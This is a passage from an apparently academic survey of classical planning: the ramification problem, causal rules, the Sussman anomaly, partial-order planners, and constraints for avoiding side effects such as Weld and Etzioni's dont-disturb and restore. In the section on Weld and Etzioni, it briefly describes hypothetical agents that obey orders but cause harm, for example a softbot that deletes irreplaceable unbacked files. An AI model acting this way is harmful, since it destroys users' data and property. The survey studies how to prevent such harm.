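A program can generate the relationships from the constraints and a list of which facts can directly influence which others. For the suitcase, the list contains two pairs, since each latch can influence the lid. The program considers each way of breaking the constraint. For example, the second latch may have gone up, leaving both latches up and the lid closed. Opening the lid would restore the constraint, and the list permits this, so the program creates a relationship for it. Lowering the first latch would also restore the constraint, but the program creates no relationship for that because the list contains no influence of one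 latch on the other. In total, the program generates four relationships for the suitcase, two for opening the lid and two for closing it.

### Where the methods disagree

Lin and Soutchanski write in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited* that the causal approaches generally agree on rules without cycles. One of Thielscher's circuits is an exception. Closing the first switch connects a lamp and activates a relay, which opens the second switch and cuts the lamp off. If the lamp lights, a nearby detector switches on and stays on. The lamp ends up off, but it may have flashed before the relay acted, so the detector may be on.

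Thielscher's method finds both outcomes, because it can apply the relationships in different orders. If the relay acts first, the lamp never lights and the detector stays off. If the lamp lights first, the detector may come on before the relay acts, and nothing later switches it off. McCain and Turner's definition yields only the outcome with the detector off. In the other outcome, the old and new states share only the closed third switch and the unlit lamp, and no rule derives an active detector from these facts and the closed first switch. Lin's axioms likewise activate the detector only if the lamp is on in the new situation.

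This difference is serious for predicting side effects because a momentary change can have a lasting consequence. A spark can start a fire, for example, and a method that examines only the final state misses the spark. Thielscher calls the single prediction too optimistic. In his view, the aim should be to exclude uncaused changes, which is not always the same as minimising change.

He also describes a trapdoor. A turkey standing on it dies when somebody opens it, but an alert turkey will never walk onto a trapdoor that is already open. McCain and Turner's rule, that being at an open trapdoor means not being alive, has the same form in both cases. If the only listed effect of luring the turkey is that it ends up at the trapdoor, the rule predicts its death either way. Thielscher's relationship applies only when the *opening* is the new change, so luring the turkey to an open trapdoor becomes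 impossible. That answer depends on the assumption that turkeys are alert, which the domain's designer put in by hand.

Approaches disagree further when effects form a cycle. Strass and Thielscher discuss two interlocked gear wheels, where each wheel's turning causes the other to turn. If both are at rest and an unrelated action occurs, completed rules like Lin's say that each wheel turns afterwards if the other does. Both wheels standing still satisfies these rules, but so does both starting to turn, each causing the other, with no outside cause. Strass and Thielscher find such loops and add formulas that require a cause from outside the loop. According to *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects* by Herzig and Varzinczak, the main approaches based on causal relations between facts also fail when an action has both kinds of effect.

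### Compiling constraints away

In many domains these difficulties never arise, and a program can convert the laws into ordinary descriptions of actions beforehand. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) does this for constraints without cycles. Its example is the water supply of a power plant, with the constraint that water enters a tank called the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working normally. When somebody turns on the pump, minimal change permits three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks.

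McIlraith reads the direction of the arrow as information about causes. If the author of a constraint wrote "water enters the header" on the right-hand side, the constraint can change that fact but not the ones on the left. The method requires that one can arrange the facts in layers, each depending only on the layers below. In the power plant, the pump and the power supply are in the bottom layer, the flow of water is above them, and an alarm that depends on the flow is at the top. The program then produces one successor state axiom per fact. For the suitcase, the axiom for the lid is

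open(do(a, s)) ↔ up1(do(a, s)) ∧ up2(do(a, s))

and substituting the latches' own axioms removes the new situation from the right-hand side:

open(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = lift1 ∨ (up1(s) ∧ a ≠ lower1)) ∧ (a = lift2 ∨ (up2(s) ∧ a ≠ lower2))

The constraint is now part of a formula about the action and the state before it, so a planner can use the formula without reasoning about causes. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, goes further with a program that turns direct effects and causal rules into add and delete lists, including conditional effects, which occur only if some condition held before the action.

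### Derived predicates in PDDL

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard input language for planners. It offers a limited kind of domain law, the derived predicate. The author of a domain gives a formula for the predicate, and the planner evaluates it afresh in every state. For the suitcase, one would write

(:derived (open) (and (up1) (up2)))

No action may list a derived predicate among its effects. This removes the ambiguity in the suitcase example, since the planner computes whether the lid is open from the latches and never the reverse. Sylvie Thiébaux, Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel proved in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* that derived predicates add expressive power, because no general translation can remove them while keeping the growth of both the domain description and the plans polynomial.

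The value of a derived predicate, however, depends only on the current state. Once a real suitcase has sprung open, its lid stays open even if somebody pushes a latch back down. Lin's single rule predicts this because the lid's state persists until something closes it, whereas a derived predicate would make the lid shut as soon as the latch went down. Derived predicates are therefore suited to facts that are true by definition, such as a block being clear when nothing is on it, but not to effects that outlast their cause, such as a vase being broken.

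### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told the best-known story about indirect effects in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb goes off.

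Its designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. The bomb explodes after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. A third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, until its bomb explodes too.

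A general rule would have corrected R1's prediction. Lin's language has a rule that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is. With the same rule for things on wagons, R1 would have predicted that the bomb would move with the wagon. R1 did foresee that the battery would move, since its plan depended on it. A general rule covers both objects, whereas an engineer who lists effects by hand is likely to list those that the task requires, which here means the battery's movement and not the bomb's.

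R1D1's deductions were correct but came too late. Thielscher's method would keep it from reasoning about the walls, because a causal relationship applies only when its trigger is among the changes, and nothing connects the wagon to the paint. The method would not keep it from reasoning about the wheels, because they do turn. Deciding which actual consequences are worth computing is closer to the philosophers' version of the frame problem than to the ramification problem.

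### The price of listing effects by hand

Many planners accept neither constraints nor derived predicates, for good reason. The STRIPS rule gives exactly one next state for each action the agent can take, whereas causal laws may give several, as in the detector circuit, or none, as with the dead turkey.

The drawback is that somebody has to write every indirect effect into every action that can produce it. Thielscher considers a main switch that feeds n circuits, each with its own switch and lamp. Describing the main switch by separate laws for every combination of switch positions takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, compared with 4n causal relationships. With ten circuits, that is 2,048 laws against 40 relationships. Planners that allow conditional effects need only 20 of them, one for turning each lamp on and one for turning it off. But if somebody connects an alarm to one of the lamps, every action that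 can light that lamp needs a new entry. A causal relationship between the lamp and the alarm covers all of these actions, including any added later.

People do forget to list some of an action's effects. Lin examined a domain about a monkey and some bananas from a published library of PDDL problems, which had inherited it through the collections of two earlier planners. The monkey can pick up a knife, a glass and a banana. In the library's version, walking changes only the monkey's own location, so whatever it is carrying stays behind. Lin added a rule for each of the three objects that the object is wherever the monkey is while the monkey has it. His program then gave the walking action six conditional effects that the published version lacks. The program compiled all 27 actions in the domain in eight seconds.

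The omission matters little when the goal is to get bananas, which may be why it was copied so often without being corrected, but it would make a check for side effects unreliable. Suppose the goal is for the monkey to be at location 1, and it walks there from location 2 carrying the knife and the glass. By the STRIPS count of Klassen and colleagues, the published action has one side effect, which is that the monkey is no longer at location 2. With Lin's rules there are five, because the knife and the glass have also each left location 2 and arrived at location 1. Adding the knife's location to the goal would not help, just as asking for a clean rug did not help when the push action's delete list left out the dirt.

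Causal laws make such omissions rarer but do not eliminate them. As Thielscher points out, no method can derive an indirect effect if the description contains no indication of it.

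## How planners stop their own actions from undoing each other

Even when a planner has complete descriptions of its actions, one action in its plan may undo a condition that another action achieved and the plan still needs. Planning researchers call this clobbering. A planner can dirty a rug and still reach its goal, but clobbering makes the plan fail, so researchers had to deal with it early.

### The Sussman anomaly

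The standard example has three blocks. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It can reach the goal in three moves by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Allen Brown came up with the problem, but it is named after Gerald Sussman, who ended his 1973 thesis about a planner called HACKER with it.

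Suppose a planner achieves one subgoal and then turns to the other. If it starts by putting A on B, it has to move C to the table first. It then has to take A off again, put B on C and put A back, for a total of five moves. If it starts by putting B on C, that takes one move, but A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. The planner has to take the tower apart, which undoes B on C, before it can put A on B. It then has to take A off, put B on C and put A back, for a total of seven moves.

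Tate (1974) observed in *Interacting Goals* that STRIPS and HACKER had only two ways of coping with such conflicts. They could try the goals in a different order, or achieve a goal again after something had undone it. Neither order avoids the conflict here, which leaves only repetition. Repetition makes plans longer than necessary, and it fails if the goal can no longer be achieved, for example if the goal was to keep an egg intact and an action broke it.

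Such a planner cannot produce the three-move plan because that plan interleaves work on the two subgoals. Moving C to the table and moving A onto B both serve the subgoal of having A on B, but B's move has to come between those two moves.

### HACKER, NOAH and NONLIN

HACKER wrote its plans as computer programs and treated their faults as bugs. Once a line of the program had achieved a goal, HACKER protected that goal for as long as the program depended on it. If a later line made the goal false during that time, it triggered an error, which HACKER classified and fixed with a standard repair.

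Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, analysed how HACKER and its successors made these repairs. When a step for one subgoal undid another subgoal, HACKER reordered the lines. But each subgoal had its own subroutine, and HACKER moved only whole subroutines, so it could not place B's move between the two moves for A. Sussman presented a solution that moved a single step across a subroutine boundary, but he regarded it as a hack. INTERPLAN (Tate, 1975) could move single steps. It detected interactions with a "ticklist", a table that summarised the problem's goal structure.

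In the same year, Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH represented plans as partial orders, leaving two steps unordered until there was a reason to put one first. After NOAH added detail to a plan, procedures called critics checked the whole plan for interactions. One critic looked for a step that would delete a condition needed by a step on another branch. In the anomaly, putting A on B covers B, which has to be clear when it moves, so the critic puts B's move first. Another critic removed redundant steps, such as a second step added to achieve the same precondition.

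NOAH rarely reconsidered a decision. It could go back and choose different objects for a step, but it could not change the order of the steps. NOAH was also hard to understand. Chapman set out to copy it exactly, and after four readings of Sacerdoti's account and three misconceived implementations, he had a working planner but no idea why it worked.

Tate's next planner, NONLIN, could backtrack when an ordering turned out badly. It also recorded which step achieved each condition and which step needed it. When NONLIN added a step, it could therefore check whether the step's effects would undo a condition that the plan relied on.

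### Causal links and threats

Planning researchers call NONLIN's record for a single condition a causal link, and later planners took it over. It consists of a producer, a condition Q that the producer makes true, and a consumer that needs Q:

producer —Q→ consumer

When one action (the producer) makes a condition Q true for a later action (the consumer) that needs it, the planner must keep Q true until the consumer acts. Another action threatens this causal link if it makes Q false and the ordering constraints so far allow it to come between the producer and the consumer.

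David McAllester and David Rosenblitt published a simple planner based on these links in 1991, which became known as SNLP. Penberthy and Weld, in *UCPOP*, extended the approach to actions with conditional effects and to statements about all objects of some kind. Both planners begin with a plan that contains only two dummy steps. Start has the initial facts as its effects, and End has the goals as its preconditions. Goals and preconditions are then the same sort of thing, and a condition is open as long as no causal link supports it. The planner repeats the following loop:

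1. If there are no open conditions left, return the plan. Otherwise pick one, say Q, which some step S needs.
2. Choose a step that makes Q true. It may be Start, another step already in the plan, or a new one.
3. Record the causal link and order the chosen step before S. If the step is new, add its preconditions to the open conditions.
4. Look for threats, both to the new link from steps already in the plan and to existing links from the new step.
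5. Resolve each threat by ordering the threatening action after the consumer (promotion) or before the producer (demotion). If the harmful effect is conditional, the planner can instead make sure that its condition is false when the action happens (confrontation).
6. If some threat has no solution, go back and make a different choice. Otherwise return to the first step.

The planner never has to reconsider which open condition it picked first, because it must support all of them eventually. It backtracks only over how to support a condition and how to resolve a threat. A planner that searches backwards through states must also try different orders of subgoals, because choosing which subgoal to work on determines when the resulting action is carried out.

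### The anomaly solved

The solution to the Sussman anomaly uses three actions:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C on A, C clear | C on table, A clear | C on A |
| Move B from the table to C | B on table, B clear, C clear | B on C | B on table, C clear |
| Move A from the table to B | A on table, A clear, B clear | A on B | A on table, B clear |

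Suppose that the planner makes a good choice each time. It could proceed like this:

1. It picks the goal B on C, adds B's move, and links it to End. The three preconditions of B's move become open.
2. It picks "B clear". This is true at the start, so it adds a link from Start to B's move.
3. It picks the other goal, A on B, and adds A's move. That move covers B, and nothing yet prevents it from coming between Start and B's move, so it threatens the link from the previous step. No action can come before Start, so the planner orders A's move after B's move.
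4. A's move needs A to be clear, which is false at the start. The planner adds C's move and links it to A's move.
5. C's move needs C to be clear, so the planner adds a link from Start. B's move covers C and could still come before C's move, so it threatens this link. The planner orders B's move after C's move.
6. The five conditions that remain open are all true at the start. The planner links them to Start and finds no more threats.

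The finished plan has ten causal links and allows only one order, which is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The two threats correspond to the two failures of the planner that achieved one subgoal at a time. That planner covered B too early when it started with A on B, and covered C too early when it started with B on C. This planner found both conflicts while the plan was still incomplete and resolved each with a single ordering constraint.

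UCPOP solved the Sussman anomaly in 0.69 seconds on an early-1990s IBM workstation, after considering 12 partial plans. Penberthy and Weld also ran it on a variation by Drew McDermott, who had expected the problem to be "almost impossible for a nonlinear planner". UCPOP solved it in 2.4 seconds after considering 20 partial plans.

### Blocking a conditional effect

Reordering actions doesn't always help. In an example that Penberthy and Weld adapted from Edwin Pednault, a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase also moves everything in it, and the action description includes this as a conditional effect on all objects. Dennett's first robot lacked such a description when it pulled out the wagon with the bomb on it.

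The paycheck must end up at home and is already there, so UCPOP supports that goal with a link from Start to End. Moving the briefcase threatens this link, and reordering can't remove the threat because the move can't come before Start or after End. But the move takes the paycheck along only if the paycheck is in the briefcase. UCPOP therefore adds the open condition that the paycheck is not in the briefcase when it moves, and supports that condition with a new action that takes the paycheck out. In the final plan, the agent removes the paycheck and puts in the dictionary, in either order, and then carries the briefcase to the office.

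If the goal did not mention the paycheck, the move would not threaten any link. The planner would put the dictionary in and take everything to the office, even though its description of the move implies that the paycheck goes too.

### Chapman's truth criterion

A partly ordered plan stands for all the complete orders that are compatible with it, which Chapman calls its completions. The planner needs to know whether a condition will hold at some point in every one of them. His answer, the modal truth criterion, reached a wider audience in a journal version of his report in 1987. For plans without variables it comes to this:

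p is certain at s ⟺ ∃t (t ≺ s ∧ t adds p) ∧ ∀C [C deletes p → (s ≺ C ∨ ∃W (C ≺ W ≺ s ∧ W adds p))]

Here s is a point in the plan, such as just before some action, and t, C and W are steps, with Start counting as a step. The symbol ≺ means "comes before in every completion". The first part requires a step t that makes p true and is certain to come before s. The second part requires every step C that deletes p either to come after s or to be followed, before s, by a step W that makes p true again. Chapman calls C a clobberer if it can do damage, and he calls W a white knight. If C comes before t, then t itself serves as W.

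When the planner has added C's move in the Sussman anomaly but has not yet ordered it relative to B's, the criterion is not met, because C is not certain to be clear just before it moves. Start makes C clear, but B's move deletes that condition and might come first, and no white knight follows to restore it. Ordering B's move after C's satisfies the criterion. Chapman derived his planner, TWEAK, by reading the criterion as a list of ways to make a condition true, including promotion and demotion.

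The criterion lets a program check a plan quickly. Ten unordered steps have 3,628,800 completions, but the program has to examine only about 1,000 combinations of t, C and W, since their number grows with the cube of the number of steps. Finding a plan is harder. Chapman proved that planning with TWEAK's actions is undecidable if the initial state may be infinite, because any computer program can then be encoded as a planning problem whose solution depends on whether the program halts.

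The fast check also depends on simple actions. In an example by McAllester, block D has room for two more blocks, and three unordered steps each put a block on it. No single step would fill D, so there is no clobberer under the criterion. But after any two of the steps, D is full and the third can't be carried out. Chapman proved that the check becomes NP-hard once effects can depend on the situation or follow from other effects, so no efficient general method for it is known. He took this as a sign that efficient general-purpose planning with richer actions was impossible.

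Kambhampati and Nau (1996) explained in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning* that this conclusion was too pessimistic. To verify an arbitrary plan, a program needs a test that is both necessary and sufficient. A planner needs only sufficient conditions, because it adds constraints that make a condition hold rather than checking whether it already does. It can overlook a partly ordered plan that works for some subtler reason, as long as it can still reach every fully ordered solution another way. UCPOP works like this, and Penberthy and Weld proved that the plans it returns are correct and that, with a suitable search strategy, it finds a plan whenever one exists. Planning is still difficult, however, because each way of resolving a threat produces another partial plan to explore, and the number of partial plans can grow exponentially.

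Kambhampati and Nau also found an error in Chapman's criterion for whether a condition might hold. Chapman had assumed that he could derive it by exchanging "necessarily" and "possibly" throughout the criterion for conditions that must hold. But a condition holds in some completion of the plan only if every step can be executed in that same completion, and checking the steps separately doesn't establish this. Deciding whether a condition might hold is NP-hard even for simple actions.

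### Purpose and side effects in SIPE

In the early 1980s, David Wilkins had already built SIPE, a planner with richer actions. Its descriptions distinguished an action's purpose, the effect the planner may choose it for, from its side effects. The purpose of putting A on B is to have A on B, and the side effects include that B is no longer clear and that A's old place is now free. SIPE deduced many such effects from general rules, a practical but limited answer to the ramification problem.

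In SIPE, whether an effect is a side effect depends on the purpose of a single action, whereas Klassen and colleagues compare the final state with the goal of the whole plan. The plan may well need a side effect in SIPE's sense. In the anomaly, for example, the only reason to move C to the table is to clear A. If the description gives C's new position as the purpose of the move, clearing A counts as a side effect, even though it is the one effect that the plan needs.

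SIPE also treated resources specially, such as a tool that only one action can use at a time. If two unordered actions needed the same resource, SIPE put one after the other. According to Chapman, SIPE was the only planner with partly ordered plans that allowed derived effects or effects that depend on the situation. He judged its handling of them incomplete and not generally correct, but thought this reasonable for engineering not meant as a formal theory.

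All of these planners have to work out which actions threaten which conditions. Pollock objects in *Goal Regression* that SNLP and UCPOP assume a program can always compute this, which may be false for an agent in a complex environment. For example, if flipping a light switch sets off a fire alarm through a chain of events, and the planner cannot derive the alarm from its description of the switch, it cannot detect that flipping the switch threatens a condition the alarm would destroy.

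### Conditions that no step needs

Even a planner that predicts every effect correctly checks for threats only to conditions that its plan uses. In the box problem, the plan that crosses the rug has causal links for the positions of the robot and the box, but none for the clean rug, because neither push requires a clean rug and the goal doesn't include one. The planner therefore doesn't treat the first push as a threat, even though it deletes rug-clean.

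Adding rug-clean to the goal makes the planner record a link from Start to End for the clean rug, and pushing the box onto the rug threatens that link. The planner can't order the push before Start or after End, and it can't use confrontation because the push dirties the rug unconditionally. It has to backtrack, and it finds the route across the bare floor.

Like the rug in the original problem, an intact vase is unprotected if no step in the plan relies on it. If a step does rely on it, the planner protects the vase only until that step is done. Suppose a robot needs the vase to carry water to a plant, and another action in its plan will knock the vase over. The planner detects the threat and resolves it by promotion, so the robot waters the plant first and breaks the vase afterwards. To keep the vase intact, the planner would also have to check for threats to conditions that its plan does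 not need. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed this extension.

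## Constraints against disturbing what the goal does not mention

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni extended UCPOP's threat check to conditions the plan does not need. They named their paper after Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which puts a robot's duty not to harm people above its duty to obey them.

Weld and Etzioni open with two agents that do what they are told but cause harm. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A "softbot" (software robot), told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. To prevent such harm, Weld and Etzioni chose constraints over a utility function that scores every state of the world. Constraints are less expressive, but they let the agent stop at any plan that satisfies them and achieves the goal. With a utility function, the agent might have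 to compare all possible plans to find the best one.

### Two kinds of constraint

The stricter kind, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to create a new violation of C at any point. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in C's variables with particular objects,

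if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the formula is true in that state. The softbot's constraint could be

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Every file must either be on the backup tape or still exist, so the agent may delete files that have a backup.

The definition refers back to the initial state, so the agent doesn't have to repair existing violations. If the constraint is that nobody else can read Al Gore's files and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave it readable. Dont-disturb constraints can also never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Weld and Etzioni write dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) to keep the agent from changing P, whether P is initially true or false. This works only if the agent checks P and ¬P separately, because their conjunction is never true in the initial state.

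The weaker kind, restore(C), applies only to the final state Wₙ. Given a goal G, it requires that

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

A restore constraint requires that whatever was true at the start be true again at the end, unless the goal implies otherwise. An agent with the constraint restore(compressed(f)) may uncompress a file to search it, but has to compress it again afterwards.

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. The agent must therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by deleting a protected file, but it should go ahead if the order only requires leaving a file uncompressed. The formula for restore is stricter than this ranking because it makes an exception only when the goal itself implies the change. A plan that leaves a file uncompressed for any other reason violates restore, but the agent still carries it out if no other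 plan achieves the goal.

In the box problem, dont-disturb(rug-clean) rules out the short route. With restore(rug-clean), the robot may push the box over the rug if it washes the rug before it finishes.

### Disavow, confront, evade or refuse

The method relies on the usual assumptions of classical planning. Weld and Etzioni also exclude general laws of the domain, so each action description has to list the action's indirect effects.

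Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects E with each constraint C. A function called violation(E, C) returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. Suppose C is P ∨ Q and the effect makes P false. This breaks the constraint only if Q is false too, so the function returns ¬Q. It returns "false" if the effect can never break the constraint and "true" if it always does. Unless the answer is "false", the planner has to choose one of four responses:

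- Disavow: if the effect was already true in the initial state, add the action anyway.
- Confront: if the effect is conditional, keep its condition false, as UCPOP does.
- Evade: add a subgoal which ensures that the condition returned by the function will be false after the action.
- Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way to achieve the subgoal.

Suppose the softbot considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the function returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The softbot can't disavow the effect, because the file exists in the initial state, and it can't use confrontation, because deletion always removes the file. It must either evade by copying paper.tex to tape first, or refuse to delete it. If it refuses, it can look for other files to delete, but if every way to free enough space destroys a protected file, it must refuse the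 whole order.

Evasion needs regression, which computes what must be true before an action for a given condition to hold after it. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, define it as a substitution. To regress a condition through an action a, replace each fact f in it with

Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a))

where Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true and Γ_¬f(a) the condition under which a makes f false. This has the same structure as Reiter's successor state axiom. Deleting a file normally has no effect on tapes, so both Γ conditions are false, and the subgoal before the deletion is simply written.to.tape(paper.tex). But suppose that deleting a file also erases its tape copy whenever synchronisation is on. Regression then gives written.to.tape(paper.tex) ∧ ¬sync-on, so the agent has to make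 the backup and turn synchronisation off.

Disavowal is useful for temporary files, because deleting a file the agent created only returns the world to its initial state. As Weld and Etzioni state the rule, however, it can permit permanent loss. Suppose the agent backs up paper.tex to tape, deletes the file, and then erases the tape. The last effect, that paper.tex is not on tape, was true in the initial state, so the planner may disavow it, even though the paper is now permanently lost. The planner should check whether the constraint was already violated at the start, not whether the effect was already true. Weld and Etzioni use this safer test for restore constraints.

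The checks take little computation. Each call to the violation function takes time O(ec), where e is the number of the action's effects and c is the number of elementary conditions in the constraint. Checking an action with four effects against a constraint with two conditions takes about eight comparisons. The impact on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe one, and if none exists it may never stop.

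### Cleaning up in a second phase

For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then goes through the plan's actions and adds a clean-up goal whenever an effect violates a restore constraint that held at the start. If the planner can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. Clean-up actions go through the same test because they can also make a mess. For example, wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner has to add sweeping or have the agent catch the crumbs.

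This procedure can fail when the goal can be achieved in two ways and only one has a side effect that can't be undone. Suppose the box robot has the constraint restore(rug-clean) but no action for washing the rug. In the first phase it picks the two-push plan because it is shorter. In the second phase it can't clean the rug, so it drops the clean-up goal and leaves the rug dirty, although the route around the rug would have satisfied the constraint. Letting the planner revise the first phase would fix this, but it might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal.

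Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated. They say this is because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and they conjecture that an agent can usually achieve clean-up goals one after another in any order. The conjecture is plausible for actions that can be undone, such as compressing a file, but no action restores a broken vase.

### What Weld and Etzioni left open

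Some tasks have to use things up, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Weld and Etzioni suggest a min-consume constraint to minimize the use of valuable resources. But finding the plan that uses the least may again require examining every plan, which they had chosen constraints to avoid.

Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. Each constraint could take an extra argument specifying whose actions it applies to, so that the agent would clean up after a user, Sam, or try to stop Sam from deleting unsaved work. But Weld and Etzioni expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. If it didn't know Sam's goals, it might undo changes Sam wanted or start tidying while Sam was still working. It might also neglect useful work to keep checking for dangers it could prevent.

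They end by asking whether these constraints are the right way to represent harm, how they relate to software safety in general, and what guarantees an agent can give about its use of resources. They also ask whether an agent could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision theory. The question they consider most important is how to drop the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that nothing else changes the world.

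### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

The standard planning language later acquired constraints on the states a plan passes through. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, introduced operators such as "always", "sometime" and "at-most-once". A user can require, for example, that a fragile block never has anything on top of it. These constraints can go in the domain file, which applies to every task in the domain, as well as in the file for a single problem. Gerevini and Long had in mind safety conditions, laws and operating procedures. PDDL3 also has soft constraints, which a plan may violate for a penalty.

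The constraint (always (rug-clean)) resembles dont-disturb(rug-clean), but it must also hold in the initial state. If the rug is initially dirty, no plan can satisfy the always constraint and the robot can't deliver the box, whereas dont-disturb would impose no restriction. To express the weaker requirement in PDDL3, a user has to write a constraint that suits the particular initial state.

TCORE, a program by Bonassi and colleagues, turns these constraints into ordinary action descriptions. For each action and each "always" constraint, it uses regression to compute the condition under which the action would violate the constraint, and adds the negation of that condition to the action's preconditions. Pushing the box onto the rug violates (always (rug-clean)) in every state, so TCORE gives that push a precondition that is never true. Any planner that supports conditional effects can then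 solve the rewritten problem.

Bonassi and colleagues tested this on 416 problems from five domains, with half an hour for each. TCORE with a standard planner solved 311, the best competing compilation solved 235, and the best planner with built-in support for the constraints solved 228. But in one domain, about purchasing and transport, TCORE solved only 22 of 98 problems, compared with 58 for its closest rival. TCORE has to write out every action for every combination of objects before it can start, and for many of these problems it never finished doing so.

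*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with methods that don't write out the combinations. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) extends the regression approach to numbers and deadlines.

### Seeing a violation coming

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest case, a condition φ that must be false in every state of the plan. The obvious method is to add ¬φ to the goal and to every action's preconditions. A planner can also search normally and discard each state where φ is true.

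Discarding such states is safe but can waste a lot of effort. If the only route from a large wing of a building to the goal crosses a protected rug, entering the wing is already a mistake, but the planner might explore every room in it and discard a state only when the robot reaches the rug. Steinmetz and colleagues have the planner recognise such regions, which they call traps, and discard them whole. A set of states is a trap if every goal state in it violates the constraint and every way out of it involves a violation. They also tried grouping states into blocks and checking whether every path from a block to the goal leads through blocks in which φ is always true.

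They ran these methods on existing benchmarks rewritten with explicit avoid conditions, and on transport problems that forbid certain combinations of roads:

| Method | Solvable tasks, any plan accepted (of 573) | Tasks proved unsolvable (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
| Add ¬φ to all preconditions and the goal | 43 | 37 |
| Discard states where φ is true | 271 | 83 |
| Also use traps (best version) | 279 | 139 |

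The first method did badly mainly because the planner's preprocessing can expand the added formulas exponentially. Traps barely helped with solvable tasks, and in three of the domains they had nothing to predict. They helped much more with proving that no acceptable plan exists. An agent that puts constraints above orders needs such proofs to tell whether an order has no acceptable plan or it just hasn't found one yet.

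### Locking everything that is not known to be free

All these methods start from a list of what to protect, whereas Zhang and colleagues start from what the robot may change. Their robot has to turn off a switch beyond a carpet. They classify each feature of the world as free, locked or unknown. The robot may change free features, such as its own location, but must never change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

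The robot plans with a linear program. Its variables x(s, a) give the expected number of times, discounted for delay, that the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximises the total reward Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to equations that make the visits agree with the transition probabilities. The locks add one more condition:

x(s, a) = 0 for every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

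This rules out any policy with even a tiny chance of reaching such a state. If a solution exists, it is the best policy that changes only free features.

The robot can improve on this policy by asking the user about unknown features, but only some are worth asking about. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and finds the route over the carpet. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which gives a route that moves a box and opens a door. By repeating this, it finds four routes in all, which between them change the carpet, two boxes and one door. No answer from the user could make it worth moving the third box or opening a door elsewhere, so the robot never asks about them. The algorithm has to plan for only five of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

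### Choosing a question by minimax regret

Suppose the robot already has a safe policy and may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. For a query q, let u(q, c) be the value of the best policy it can safely follow after the answer if c is the set of unknown features that are really free. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

The maximum regret of a query q is the most the robot could lose by asking q instead of a better query q′ of the same size. The robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret.

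For example, suppose a safe route takes ten steps and there are three rugs. Crossing A and B takes five steps, crossing only A takes six, and crossing only C also takes six. The robot may ask about two rugs:

| Query | Worst case | Steps after this query | Steps after the best query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Only C is free | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A and C | A and B are free, C is locked | 6 | 5 | 1 |
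| B and C | A and B are free, C is locked | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The fastest route crosses A and B, but if the robot asks about those two, it could end up taking the ten-step route even though C was free. It asks about A and C instead, and loses at most one step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always matched an exhaustive search over queries and was faster as k grew. A greedy method that builds the query from the most promising routes did about as well for small queries. The methods differed most when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, and hardly differed when it could ask about nearly all of them.

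### When no safe policy is known

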